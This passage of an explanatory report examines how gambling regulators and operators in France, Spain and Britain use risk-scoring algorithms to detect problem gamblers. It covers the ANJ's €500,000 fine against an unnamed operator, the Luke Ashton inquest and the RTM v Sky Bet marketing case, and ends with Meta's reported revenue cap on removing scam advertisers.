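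Most operators have introduced more individualised measures for the customers they flag, such as ending bonuses. PMU phones some of its highest-risk customers, but only once they have entered the top risk category three times, which the ANJ considers too late. PMU's plan also included no way to tell whether its interventions lead people back to moderate gambling. FDJ limits daily stakes for online customers in its highest category and phones the most serious cases. It has given the ANJ some evidence that both measures help, but it doesn't use its power to restrict, suspend or close the accounts of the worst affected.

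Some flagged customers don't think they have a problem. A report by France's gambling mediator, published by the ANJ (2026), describes for the first time messages from players who were surprised to receive a warning. The report treats these messages as an early sign that operators are taking more responsibility, but they could equally reflect more false alarms. The number of messages can't show which explanation is right.

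### Spain and the Netherlands

Regulators in Spain and the Netherlands are working on similar algorithms. The ANJ gives no details of the Dutch project, but its annual report includes an interview with Mikel Arana, the head of the Spanish regulator.

A Spanish decree of 2023 requires operators to detect risky gambling but lets each operator define what counts as risky. Arana says that nearly two-thirds of operators classify fewer than 1% of their customers as at risk, while six classify more than 4%. Some of that variation may come from differences in what the operators offer, but it could also arise if companies with similar customers choose very different thresholds.

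The Spanish regulator is using a different proxy for harm, medical diagnoses. Two associations of recovering gamblers and a university hospital near Barcelona gave it access to 506 diagnoses of people treated for gambling addiction. It could match these patients with their past online gambling because it too collects data from every operator. A diagnosis is stronger evidence of harm than a questionnaire or a self-exclusion, but most problem gamblers never seek treatment, and those who do may have unusually severe problems. An algorithm trained on these patients could miss people at an earlier stage, when a warning might do more good.

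The biggest difference from France is that the Spanish algorithm will be compulsory. The decree requires every operator to use the regulator's mechanism once it exists, and it prescribes specific protections for customers with risky gambling behaviour. An operator that now flags fewer than 1% of its customers could no longer decide who qualifies for those protections.

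## The French operator fined in 2026 for under-rating its riskiest customers

French operators still choose their own thresholds, but they can be fined for choosing badly. In July 2026 the ANJ's sanctions commission fined a major online betting company €500,000 for rating 29 customers as less at risk than they were. The published decision, *Affaire n° 2026/031* (ANJ, 2026), identifies the firm only as "société X" (Company X).

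The ANJ's board brings the charge in such cases and the commission judges it. The commission is independent of the board, and its six members come from France's highest administrative, judicial and audit courts, according to the ANJ's annual report. The commission agreed that Company X had broken the law but rejected the board's claim that the failure was company-wide.

### How the investigators chose 30 customers

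The ANJ's investigators took Company X's records for October 2023 to March 2024 and scored all its customers on seven indicators:

- how often they deposited money
- how many deposits they lost
- how often they gambled
- how many bets they placed
- how they set and changed their own limits
- whether they had excluded themselves
- how many accounts they had opened with the company

Frequent changes to a limit can mean that someone keeps trying and failing to regain control. The investigators examined the 30 customers with the highest scores. Company X suspected the investigators of using the ANJ's new algorithm, but the commission found no sign of this.

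The board brought charges over 29 of the 30. Company X had not flagged six of them at all and had placed the other 23 below its top risk tier. So in most cases its system had noticed a problem, but the company had underestimated how serious it was.

The commission ruled that an operator has to identify a customer's actual level of risk. Company X did not meet this duty by flagging most of the 29 customers at a lower level, or by raising some of their ratings later. Otherwise, an operator could comply by putting thousands of people in a bottom tier that triggers almost no action.

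### What the company did for them

The commission found that Company X had given 25 of the 29 customers too little help. Two got nothing, and ten got only automatic e-mails. The company stopped sending promotional offers to another 12, which the commission considered too weak a response. (These groups add up to 24, and the decision has no information on what happened to the twenty-fifth customer.) Company X didn't refer any of the 25 to a support organisation or a health professional.

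24 of the 30 customers kept receiving bonuses and benefits in kind, worth €43,966 in total, or about €1,830 each. Two received promotional offers even though the company had barred them from such offers shortly before the six months began.

It is unclear how customers could be cut off from offers and still collect bonuses. The loyalty programme may have been separate from the offers, since Company X later promised to stop paying monthly loyalty bonuses to customers at risk levels 2 and 3. If so, a higher risk rating alone would not have stopped the bonuses.

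The commission distinguished between removing an incentive to gamble and limiting gambling directly, such as by capping the number and size of bets. Company X had suspended a few accounts, but never for more than a few days. The company said that four of these customers had used fraud to get around its responsible-gambling rules. The commission found that the company had not meant the suspensions to help customers gamble less.

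### The company's defence

The commission rejected most of Company X's legal and technical arguments quickly.

| Company X's argument | The commission's answer |
|---|---|
| French law doesn't define excessive or pathological gambling, so an operator can't break a duty to detect it. | A ministerial order of 2021 explains the duty clearly enough and lists warning signs. |
| Detection only serves to get people help, and the board brought no charge over the help given to four of the 29. | Detection and help are separate duties, although these four errors alone would not have justified a fine. |
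| Changing a running bet creates a cancellation and a new bet in the records, which inflates the number of bets. | Those changes are gambling activity too and can count. |
| Limits follow customers when they close an account and open another, so not every recorded change is a warning sign. | Investigators can count both setting a limit and changing one. |
| Some customers had excluded themselves before the six months under review. | A recent self-exclusion can be evidence of a continuing problem. |
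| The company had no duty at the time to stop bonuses for customers at risk. | It had to help them control their gambling by every relevant and proportionate means. |

Company X also argued that it had taken the measures in its annual action plan, which the ANJ had approved. The commission answered that neither the plan nor the examples in the ministerial order list everything an operator must do. The order requires operators to make every necessary effort to detect problem gamblers and to be able to prove that they did.

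Approval is a weak defence in any case, because the ANJ approves plans that it considers inadequate. In *Décision n° 2026-021 du 22 janvier 2026* (2026), for example, it found that SPS Betting France, which came under FDJ's control through the purchase of Kindred, still detected too few players for its size and that its evaluation of its own interventions needed much improvement. (Nothing suggests that SPS is Company X.) The ANJ approved the plan anyway, on condition that SPS fix these problems, and warned that failure to do so could lead to a sanctions case.

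Company X argued that its measures had worked, citing an average fall of 28% in the 29 customers' net losses. In its first submission, it said this figure compared the 90 days before it acted with the 90 days after. In May 2026, it said the figure compared the 90 days before the six-month review period with the 90 days after that period. It is unlikely that both comparisons would give exactly 28%.

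Regression to the mean could distort the first comparison. It is less likely to distort the second, because both 90-day periods fall outside the months in which the investigators looked for extreme gambling. But neither comparison has a comparison group, and with only 29 people, a few who ran out of money or moved to another site could account for much of the fall. The commission didn't discuss the 28% in its reasoning.

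### Whether 30 extreme cases show a structural failure

The board argued that a company that mishandles 29 of 30 cases has a structural problem, and that these cases showed how it treated obvious problem gamblers in general. The commission disagreed because the board had not compared the 30 customers with others who scored above some threshold, or with those whom Company X had flagged and helped.

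The objection is sound because the 30 highest scorers are not a random sample. Suppose two operators each have 5,000 problem gamblers. The first under-rates only its 29 most extreme customers, perhaps because a software fault affects people who bet very often. The second under-rates 4,000. An investigator who examines the top 30 at each company could find 29 errors at both, although the first operator's error rate is 0.6% and the second's is 80%.

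The board's inference was still a reasonable suspicion. These customers lost an average of about €23,600 in six months and should have been among the easiest to recognise. A system that under-rates them will probably under-rate people with fainter signs too, so the second operator in the example is more realistic than the first. But unusual habits could also have the most influence at the top of the ANJ's list. Someone who constantly changes running bets, for example, would have a very high bet count.

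A random sample would have been much better evidence. The investigators already had a score for every customer, so they could have drawn 300 customers at random from those above a chosen score and looked up how Company X had rated them. If half the ratings had been too low, the estimate would have been accurate to within about six percentage points.

The commission did not need proof of a structural failure to impose a fine, because an operator owes these duties to every active customer.

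### From 5,135 customers to more than 30,000

Company X's own figures are better evidence of a wider problem than the board's 30 cases. The company said it had identified and helped 5,135 problem gamblers, apparently during the six months under review. It later told the commission that it had identified more than 30,000 after corrective measures. The commission mentioned both figures but still considered a structural failure unproven.

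If the two counts are comparable, the company had been finding only about one in six of the customers its newer system would flag. An operator can produce a sixfold rise in flags just by lowering its threshold, with the same model and the same customers. For example, if the number of customers above a given risk score halves with every five points, lowering the threshold from 60 to 47 multiplies the number of flags by about six.

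Choice seems to have played a large part. Company X already had the deposits, bets and limit changes in its records, and its old system had flagged 23 of the 29, but at too low a level. The rise also came while the regulator was pressing every operator to find more problem gamblers.

But the counts may not be comparable. If 5,135 covers six months and 30,000 covers everyone identified between April 2024 and the hearing in June 2026, the second period is four and a half times as long. At the old rate, Company X would have identified about 23,000 people in that time, although some would have been repeats, so most of the apparent improvement could come from the longer period. The later figure could also include customers in lower risk tiers.

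A better model could also explain part of the rise. The commission accepted that Company X had improved its algorithm and enlarged its player-protection team. The old system missed six customers entirely, and it may have ranked them too low for any reasonable threshold to flag them. Growth in the number of customers can't explain much, because the French online market grew far too slowly. Some of the 30,000 are presumably false alarms.

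The company or the ANJ could use the 2023–24 records to tell these explanations apart. Running the old model on those records with the new threshold would show how many more customers the company could have flagged without better technology, and running the new model on them would show what the new algorithm added. Even if the threshold had a large effect, that wouldn't prove Company X set it high to protect revenue, and the commission made no finding about its motive.

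### The size of the fine

The fine looks heavy or trivial depending on the comparison.

| Sum | Amount | Fine as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of the 29 customers in six months | €683,355 | 73% |
| Company X's net gain from them | €190,502 | 262% |
| Revenue from all its problem gamblers in 2023, according to the ANJ | €187 million | 0.27% |
| Revenue from all its problem gamblers in 2024, according to the ANJ | €189 million | 0.26% |

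The net gain is Company X's own figure. The decision doesn't explain why this gain is so much smaller than the customers' losses, though taxes and other costs may account for some of the gap.

The commission's rapporteur, who prepared the case, had proposed a fine of €150,000, which would have left the company about €40,000 better off for neglecting these customers. The board wanted at least €683,355 and suggested that the fine could reach several million. The law allows a fine of up to 5% of the company's annual turnover from its licensed activities. If the board was right that problem gamblers alone brought in €189 million a year, the maximum would have been more than €9 million.

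The €187 million and €189 million are much less certain than the other sums. (The ANJ blanked them out in one part of the published decision but left them visible in another.) The board took national estimates of how much gambling revenue comes from problem gamblers and applied them to Company X's revenue. An operator with the same revenue from the same types of gambling would get the same result, even if it protected its customers far better. Company X said the estimate was outdated and its method doubtful, and the commission based the fine on the 29 customers instead. If the estimate is roughly right, the fine equals about one day of the company's revenue from problem gamblers.

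The fine exceeded Company X's net gain from the 29 customers. But an operator deciding how to treat such people also has to consider how likely it is to be caught. If proper help would have cost Company X its whole net gain, neglecting these customers would still have been more profitable as long as the chance of this fine was below 38%. The commission counted only the cases that investigators had examined, so the customer with the thirty-first highest score added nothing to the fine. For most customers, the expected penalty, F in the earlier formula, would be close to zero. The fine also came more than two years after the end of the period under review.

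The commission's largest fine, €800,000 in March 2025, was for a much simpler failure. On Apple devices, another operator's software turned self-exclusions requested in months into days, so a customer who asked for 12 months got 12 days. The ANJ's annual report says this affected nearly 7,000 players over two years. The fine was about €114 per affected customer, compared with about €17,000 in Company X's case. The greater difficulty of counting the victims of a badly chosen threshold than those of a software fault may explain part of the difference.

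In the earlier case, the commission also ordered the operator to display the penalty on its home page and in its apps for 15 days. The board asked for publicity again in 2026, arguing that Company X's customers needed to know, but the commission refused without giving a reason. In the trade press, neither *ANJ fines unnamed operator €500,000 for not identifying high-risk players* (Evans, 2026) nor Gaming Intelligence named the company. As long as the company stays anonymous, it is unlikely to lose customers or sponsors over the fine.

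Company X had two months to appeal after being notified of the decision. The commission signed it on July 10 and the ANJ published it on July 15, so the deadline probably passed in September 2026. There appears to be no public report of an appeal, although an appeal by an unnamed company could easily go unnoticed.

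## Two British cases: a Betfair customer's death and Sky Bet's use of customer data

The French decision gives only totals for Company X's 29 customers. Two British cases each followed one customer and show in more detail how a company's software assessed someone who was losing control. Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer, died in 2021, and an inquest examined how the company had treated him. A man the courts call RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming (Sky Bet) for using his data to sell him more gambling. Both companies now belong to Flutter, the world's largest online gambling group.

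### Luke Ashton's last months at Betfair

Ashton took his own life in April 2021, aged 40. He had earlier run up debts of £18,000, according to Guernsey Press (2023). He bet almost entirely on Betfair's exchange, where customers bet against each other and the company takes a commission on winning bets.

In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths* (2023), the coroner, Ivan Cartwright, found that Ashton had had a gambling disorder since at least 2019 and that it contributed to his decision to end his life. Cartwright also found that Ashton had tried to protect himself by barring himself from some products and limiting his deposits or losses, and that his gambling, deposits and losses were most intense in his last ten weeks. His widow's solicitors, Leigh Day, said in *Coroner concludes Luke Ashton died as a result of gambling disorder* (2023) that they believed no previous inquest had recorded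 gambling disorder as the cause of a suicide.

Betfair rated Ashton low-risk in the months before he died. From July 2019 until his death, the company did nothing about his gambling except send him e-mails about protective tools. Cartwright concluded that Betfair should have made more effort and had missed opportunities "which may possibly have changed the outcome". According to Leigh Day, an expert told the inquest that Betfair should have taken further steps, such as phoning Ashton, restricting his gambling or closing his account.

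Cartwright raised three concerns with Flutter, the Gambling Commission and the government. The first was that the protective tools were no substitute for real contact with someone whose problem was getting worse. The second was that the algorithm had missed Ashton, partly because his gambling was not exceptional compared with other customers'. The third was that Betfair seemed to judge its responsibilities only by what the regulator required, rather than by good practice.

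### Why the model rated him low-risk

Flutter explained the rating in its reply to the coroner, *Inquest touching on the death of Luke Ashton* (2023). Every day, its model compares each customer's behaviour with how past customers behaved before they excluded themselves. By 2023 the model used 370 attributes, more than it had in 2021. Separate controls check for markers of harm such as sudden increases in deposits and overnight gambling. Trained staff talk to customers with a high rating, while those with a low rating get an e-mail.

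The company gave several reasons for Ashton's low rating. He used the exchange almost exclusively, and Flutter considers it its safest product. He never asked for free bets, complained to customer services or used several payment methods. He deposited money only 1.5 times a week on average, and often had cash left in the account. His hours, bets and losses were unremarkable for an exchange customer.

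The deposit figure is an average over the whole period from July 2019, so it can stay low even if deposits rose sharply near the end. A customer who deposited once a week for 84 weeks and then six times a week for the last ten would still average only about 1.5 deposits a week. Flutter's reply doesn't give a separate figure for Ashton's last ten weeks, when the coroner found his gambling most intense.

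Comparing him with other exchange customers had a similar effect. Some of them bet large volumes on both sides of the same event, much as traders buy and sell shares, so a man who has quadrupled his betting may still look average beside them. The European standard calls for operators to compare customers with their own past as well, and Flutter added such measures to its model in 2022, after Ashton's death.

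The most troubling reason Flutter gives is that Ashton had excluded himself in 2017 from casino-style games, whose players are more likely to be problem gamblers. His attempt to stop one kind of gambling thus became part of the case for rating him safe. But a customer who has barred himself from everything else he used to play is quite different from one who uses only the exchange because it suits him.

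Flutter defends its view of the exchange by citing 2018 national survey data, which included no problem gamblers among people who gambled online only on exchanges. It admits that the samples were fairly small. With no cases in a sample of 50, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Among everyone who used an exchange, including those who also gambled in other ways, 9.3% were problem gamblers. Flutter also notes that exchange customers exclude themselves half as often as customers of its bookmaking service. But self-exclusion is also the proxy label used to train its model, so the lower rate is weak support for the model's assessments.

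A wish to protect revenue doesn't obviously explain the failure. On an exchange, most of what one customer loses goes to other customers, and Betfair keeps only its commission. Ashton's losses therefore probably earned the company much less than the same losses on slot games would have. The coroner made no finding about motive.

### Counting contacts

By its own count, Betfair interacted with 11.5% of its customers in 2021. Flutter interprets the Gambling Commission's later guidance as expecting at least 6.8%, a figure that takes account of how common problem gambling is in the activities those customers use. But under the Commission's earlier guidance an e-mail could count as an interaction, and only 2.1% of customers had a conversation with staff or had a measure such as a limit imposed on them.

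If 6.8% is a fair estimate of how many customers were in trouble, these stronger measures could have reached at most 31% of them, even if Betfair had chosen every person correctly. Ashton met the threshold for an e-mail but not for a conversation, which might have helped him more.

Flutter also ties staff bonuses to raising the share of customers who use protective tools, a measure that would have counted Ashton as a success because he used them. At Betfair, this share rose from 21% in July 2021 to 37% two years later. Some of the rise may have happened without any effort by staff, because new customers must set a deposit limit when they register.

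The company's other main measure is the share of each year's revenue that comes from customers who self-exclude during that year. This is better than Kindred's figure in one respect, because a detection model can't lower it by missing people. But it still counts any problem gambler who never self-excludes as safe.

### What one missed customer can show

Ashton's case can't establish how many problem gamblers Betfair's model missed. A model that caught 90% of a site's 10,000 problem gamblers would be far better than any published system, but it would still miss 1,000. If interventions save lives, inquests into customers' deaths will also disproportionately involve people the model missed, however good it is. The French commission had a similar objection to judging Company X by its 30 most extreme customers.

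The case also cannot show that a phone call would have saved him. The Norwegian trial found that calls reduce gambling on average, but it did not measure suicide, and the coroner said only "may possibly".

A single case can reveal a design fault that affects everyone in the same position, and Flutter's later changes suggest that many people were in Ashton's. In June 2021 it began to impose a deposit limit of at most £1,000 a month on anyone returning from self-exclusion. It later extended this to customers who had returned since November 2019, which added limits to another 6,000 accounts. Most of those customers were probably in much less danger than Ashton, but Flutter had let them all return without a compulsory limit.

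Flutter wrote that a customer in Ashton's situation could not repeat the same losses today. As proof, it singled out two improvements, the deposit limit and a credit check at set levels of deposits, and said he would have triggered the credit check three times. Both are simple rules that apply regardless of a customer's risk score. The letter doesn't include the score the 2023 model would have given him. Flutter could have run that model on his account as it stood in February 2021 and told the coroner the result. To find out whether the model had improved overall, Flutter would have to do the same for a large sample of customers with known problems, and also report how many unharmed customers the model flagged.

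Flutter can't put a strict rule on every sign of trouble. According to the letter, simple thresholds by themselves would produce an "unmanageable volume of false positives", and the earlier arithmetic on false alarms supports this. But returning from self-exclusion is a much stronger sign than betting at night, for example, and a limit of £1,000 a month still allows a lot of gambling.

### Two pictures of one Sky Bet customer

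Betfair's model failed to detect that Ashton was in trouble. Sky Bet's marketing side noticed RTM's heavy gambling and treated it as a sales opportunity.

RTM lost about £46,000 over roughly ten years and has since recovered from his gambling addiction. He asked Sky Bet for the data it held on him, and obtained much more through his lawsuit. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that the records filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. They showed that Sky Bet had sent him at least 1,389 marketing e-mails in 2017 and 2018, almost two a day. The company labelled him a "high-value" customer, and one to "win back" when he stopped gambling.

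Sky Bet kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*. Its marketing team fed them into propensity models, which predict how likely a customer is to do something. One model estimated whether a person who bet before matches would also bet during them. Another identified bingo players who might try side games. A third flagged customers with "abnormally high" activity on a product so that Sky Bet could improve its offers to them. A system for finding problem gamblers might use much the same flag to prompt a phone call to the customer.

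Sky Bet had systems for protecting customers. DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers* describes its data scientists' work on this, and the company's 2018 e-mail trial, discussed earlier, used a model that predicted self-exclusion. But these systems did not stop the marketing to RTM. In passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the trial judge found that the company never rated him risky enough to stop marketing to him. The judge also found that the company had set the financial triggers for stopping "beyond the realistically possible reach of a man of the claimant's modest means", even though he was spending everything he could get.

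A trigger set at a fixed sum in pounds can miss customers on low incomes. If marketing stops only when a customer loses £5,000 in a month, someone who takes home £1,800 a month can lose all of it every month and still get offers. The French formula partly avoids this problem by measuring losses against the customer's usual deposit.

### Why selling is easier to automate than protecting

Marketing and protective models can use the same deposits and bets, but they are trained on different outcomes. Marketing is the easier task because the company knows within days of sending an e-mail whether the customer placed a bet, and it can use that result to choose the next offer. The judge described this as "a continuous feedback loop". Harm may take months to appear, and a protective model can be trained only on a proxy label such as self-exclusion.

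The costs of a mistake differ too. Suppose a bonus e-mail costs a penny to send and earns £5, after paying for the bonus, from each customer who responds. Sending it pays if the chance of a response is above one in 500. The operator in the earlier example wouldn't phone a customer until the chance of harm reached one in four. A company can apply both thresholds sensibly by its own standards and still send a harmed customer hundreds of offers without ever phoning them.

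Sky Bet's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk. A company that knows this could easily use its risk scores to decide who receives marketing. It could stop marketing to everyone whose score is even slightly raised, well below the level at which it would restrict their gambling. That would barely affect unharmed customers, but it would presumably shrink the company's list of its best sales prospects.

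VIP schemes combine the two roles in one relationship. The Gambling Commission says they are for customers of high commercial value, who often get gifts, hospitality and personal incentives from a dedicated team. It has repeatedly linked them to harm. Since 2020 British operators have had to check that a customer can afford their gambling and shows no signs of harm before making them a VIP, and a named senior manager must answer for the scheme. RTM's case shows that these rules are not enough, because a customer of modest means can get intensive marketing from an algorithm without having a VIP host.

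In a similar American case, the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in April 2025, alleging that they use customers' data to identify people with gambling problems and target them with bonuses to keep them betting. The allegations are unproven, and the city would need internal records like those RTM obtained to show that the companies' marketing singled out people in trouble. If the records showed only that it favoured heavy gamblers, the companies could argue that most heavy gamblers are fine.

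### RTM's consent and the appeal

RTM's case depended on whether he had agreed to the marketing. European data protection law, which also applied in Britain at the time, lets a company rely on a person's consent only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. RTM began to get direct marketing in July 2017. According to Sky Bet's records, in April 2018 he scrolled through new terms, ticked the boxes and kept his existing marketing preferences. He said he hadn't read the privacy notice and didn't remember any of this.

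In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that the Sky Bet customer's consent to the use of his data was not good enough. She accepted that he had signalled agreement, but found that he had done so to carry on gambling and that his craving had impaired his ability to choose. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she confined the decision to the facts of his case and noted that the industry had changed since.

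The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that consent depends on what a person communicates and the circumstances in which the company asks, not on their state of mind.

| Question | High Court, January 2025 | Court of Appeal, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a gambling problem invalidate consent? | Yes, if it impairs the person's ability to choose freely | No, the test is objective |
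| Did Sky Bet use cookies to personalise the direct marketing he complained about? | Yes | There was no evidence that it did |
| Was profiling him for marketing unlawful? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Result | Sky Bet liable | Ruling set aside, case to return to the High Court |

According to the evidence, Sky Bet built its profiles mainly from customers' own transactions, although press coverage of the first ruling gave a lot of attention to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. An operator that stopped tracking people around the internet could therefore still do most of what Sky Bet did to RTM.

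Warby's main argument was that no company could comply with the High Court's test. However clear the form, some people who tick the box will have an addiction that the company cannot know about. A shop selling alcohol would face the same problem, as would a company whose customer was being blackmailed by someone else. Warby doubted that lawmakers had intended such a test, and pointed out that RTM seemed to have wanted the marketing, perhaps even craved it. Collins Rice had treated that craving as a reason to doubt that RTM was choosing freely. Her approach was a large step, because the law usually holds adults to unwise decisions, but marketing that feeds a compulsion is also an unusual thing to consent to.

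The impossibility argument is weaker for a company that scores its customers every day for signs of addiction than for one that knows nothing about them. Sky Bet and the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, proposed a compromise under which a customer's gambling problem would count if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby rejected this too, partly because courts would have to investigate both the customer's state of mind and the company's.

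He did leave open the possibility that, even with valid consent, processing someone's data could be unfair if the company knew or should have known that a condition had compromised their ability to choose. RTM's claims of unfairness are still undecided, but so far he has based them on Sky Bet's privacy notices, not on what it knew about his gambling. RTM has also appealed on consent. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court gave him permission in part on September 28, 2026.

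The appeal did not contradict the findings about how Sky Bet's marketing and protection systems had treated RTM. Sky Bet told reporters in 2025 that it had significantly changed its controls over the previous six years.

### When a company ought to know

An operator's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem has also mattered in British courts. After a customer named Gibson unsuccessfully sued Betfair over his losses, the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) concluded from the case that operators owe gamblers no general duty of care, but have to intervene when they know, or should know, that someone is a problem gambler. At the RTM trial, Sky Bet's lawyers conceded that an operator can't claim a legitimate interest in marketing to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler.

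If a company were held responsible only for what it actually knew, it would benefit from poor detection. It cannot claim ignorance of a customer its model has flagged, but it can flag fewer customers by raising the threshold. A rule based on what the company should have known removes this advantage, but only if a court can work out what a competent system would have found in the customer's records. To do that, the court would need to see the model's inputs, thresholds and error rates. Operators treat these as trade secrets, and even Flutter's unusually detailed letter to the coroner gives neither Ashton's score nor the score at which someone would have spoken to him.

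Publishing the methods would let courts, regulators and rival companies compare them. Some customers would learn to avoid detection, which is the usual objection to publishing, but a gambler who spreads out his deposits to escape a phone call must already suspect that he has a problem. France has published its whole formula despite this objection.

### British rules on strong signs of harm

The Gambling Commission has tightened its rules since Ashton died and Sky Bet marketed to RTM. Online operators must now act automatically when they find strong indicators of harm, without waiting for an employee to look at the account. Staff must then review how the process worked in each case, and the customer can contest the decision. Operators must also stop marketing to these customers and prevent them from taking new bonuses.

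These are the right actions, and the ban on marketing connects the selling and protecting systems, which were not connected at Sky Bet. But the rules apply to strong indicators "as defined within the licensee's processes", so each operator still decides who qualifies. Under its old definitions, Betfair would have had no duty to act automatically on Ashton, because it rated him low-risk. Sky Bet could have gone on e-mailing RTM, because he never reached its triggers. The Commission can challenge a poor definition only after it discovers the problem.

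Penalties have tended to follow failures that are easier to see. In 2023 William Hill agreed to pay £19.2 million after the Commission found, among other things, that it had let a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The same year, the Commission fined Paddy Power, another Flutter brand, £490,000 for sending a promotion to people who had excluded themselves. In both cases, an investigator could establish the failure from the amount spent or a list of customers. To show that a model should have given someone like Ashton a higher risk rating, the Commission would have to argue about how the model weighs hundreds of attributes.

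### Checks on money the operator can't see

In July 2026 Britain confirmed a further safeguard, financial risk assessments, which use information from outside the operator. They are meant to identify customers who cannot afford their losses, which Sky Bet's triggers failed to do in RTM's case. Credit records can show missed payments and growing debts even if a customer's gambling looks ordinary.

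The assessments won't catch everyone, because they begin only after a customer's losses reach a set level. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport had proposed £2,000 in 90 days. RTM's £46,000 over ten years averages about £1,130 per 90 days. He presumably lost much more in his worst periods, but a person on a low income could stay below that level for years and still be ruined. A simpler check, in force since February 2025, starts when a customer has deposited £150 more than they have withdrawn in 30 days. Someone losing at RTM's average rate would have triggered it, but it covers only public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments for unpaid debts, and many people gamble away their wages without having either on record.

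Ashton's case suggests that the effect of a check depends heavily on the action that follows it. Flutter said that its own credit checks would "potentially" have led it to limit his deposits to between £100 and £1,000 a month, depending on the results. A £100 limit would have left him hardly able to gamble, but he could still have lost £12,000 a year with a limit of £1,000.

Operators object that although the policy covers a small percentage of customers, it affects a larger share of their business, because those customers are often their highest spenders. The law firm Harris Hagan reports that the Gambling Commission recognises this concern. Some operators also say that the real friction comes after a check finds a problem. The Commission replies that this is the point of the policy, since identifying financially vulnerable customers is only the first step.

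Harris Hagan's summary also says that any evaluation should examine whether the support helps customers gamble sustainably or simply moves them to betting shops, other operators or illegal sites. Shared credit data has an advantage here over any one company's model, because the debts a customer takes on to cover losses at several sites can appear in a credit check at each one. But no licensed operator will check customers who move to an illegal site.

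## Meta's threshold for removing scam advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reportedly wrote down how much revenue its detection system may cost, which none of the gambling companies discussed so far is known to have done. According to an internal document, for the first half of 2025 Meta barred the team that vets suspicious advertisers from any action that could cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. Meta says this was not a hard limit.

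Reuters journalists described this and many other internal documents in late 2025 and won a Pulitzer Prize for the work. The articles appear in full on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year and that it showed them to users 15 billion times a day.

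### Who pays and who is harmed

A problem gambler is both the operator's customer and the person harmed, whereas scam advertisers on Facebook are Meta's customers and harm its users, who pay Meta nothing. One of the better arguments for leaving a flagged gambler alone is that adults may have a right to gamble. That argument doesn't extend to scammers, because nobody has a right to defraud people. False alarms still harm honest advertisers, some of them small businesses that depend on Facebook for sales.

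Scam ads also cause more harm relative to revenue than gambling does. A gambling operator receives what its gamblers lose, but Meta receives only part of what scam victims lose. Scammers will stop advertising if the ads cost more than they bring in, so if the $7 billion came from scams that were profitable overall, their victims lost more than $7 billion a year.

Scammers also work hard to evade detection, which most gamblers don't. But an investigator can often establish that an ad is fraudulent, while problem gambling may be visible only to the gambler.

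### From suspicion to a ban

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If the probability is lower but the advertiser still seems likely to be a scammer, Meta charges it higher prices and keeps running its ads.

If the scores are accurate, 19 in 20 advertisers who score exactly 95% are scammers. Letting them all stay would spare one honest advertiser for every 19 scammers who keep advertising. A threshold of 95% makes sense if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much damage as a missed scammer. For a threshold of 60%, the ratio is 1.5.

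An example with invented scores shows how many scammers a high threshold leaves in place. Suppose 1,000 advertisers score 60% or more, and each spends $10,000 in six months. They are split equally among five score bands. Scammers make up 65% of the advertisers in the 60–70% band, 75% in the 70–80% band, 85% in the 80–90% band, 92.5% in the 90–95% band and 98% in the 95–100% band.

| Ban threshold | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Scammers who stay | Spending by banned advertisers |
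|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 831 | 169 | 0 | $10 million |
| 70% | 701 | 99 | 130 | $8 million |
| 80% | 551 | 49 | 280 | $6 million |
| 90% | 381 | 19 | 450 | $4 million |
| 95% | 196 | 4 | 635 | $2 million |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 95% spares 165 honest advertisers but also keeps 635 scammers, almost four for each honest one spared. Any scammers who score below 60% stay under either threshold.

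Meta could pause a suspicious advertiser's ads until the advertiser proves its identity, instead of banning it or charging it more. An honest business would lose some time but keep its account.

### How a revenue cap limits the threshold

If the team may not give up more than $3 million, only one of the five thresholds in the table, 95%, is still available, so the cap in effect determines the threshold.

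Better AI would help only a little. A perfect detector would flag all 831 scammers and no honest advertisers, but those scammers spend $8.3 million, so under the cap the team could ban only 300 of them. The cap also encourages the team to target small scammers, because banning a large one uses up more of the allowance.

At Meta, 0.15% of revenue came to about $135 million for the six months. High-risk scam ads bring in about $3.5 billion in that time, so the team could have removed only about 4% of them by value. The manager in charge wrote that the allowance covered both scam ads and harmless ads the team blocked by mistake. "Let's be cautious," the manager added. "We have specific revenue guardrails."

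Other figures suggest that the cap was looser than it sounds. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month, so losing two months of that revenue would have nearly reached the cap. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction almost 19 times the cap. Other teams' work or growth in honest advertising might have accounted for most of that reduction.

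A ban also costs Meta less than the advertiser would have spent, because another advertiser buys the ad space. If a scammer would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses $1. It is unclear whether Meta calculated the 0.15% this way.

Reuters doesn't report any document saying that Meta chose 95% because of the cap, and the motive can't be inferred from the threshold alone. But Meta was more lenient with big spenders. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" were not removed after more than 500 strikes. That is a lot of evidence about any advertiser, even though large ones run more ads and so have more chances to break a rule.

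### Charging suspected scammers more

Advertisers on Facebook compete for space in automated auctions. Since 2024, Meta has applied what it calls a penalty bid, which makes suspected scammers pay more than other advertisers to win. Meta therefore sells fewer scam ads but earns more from each one it sells.

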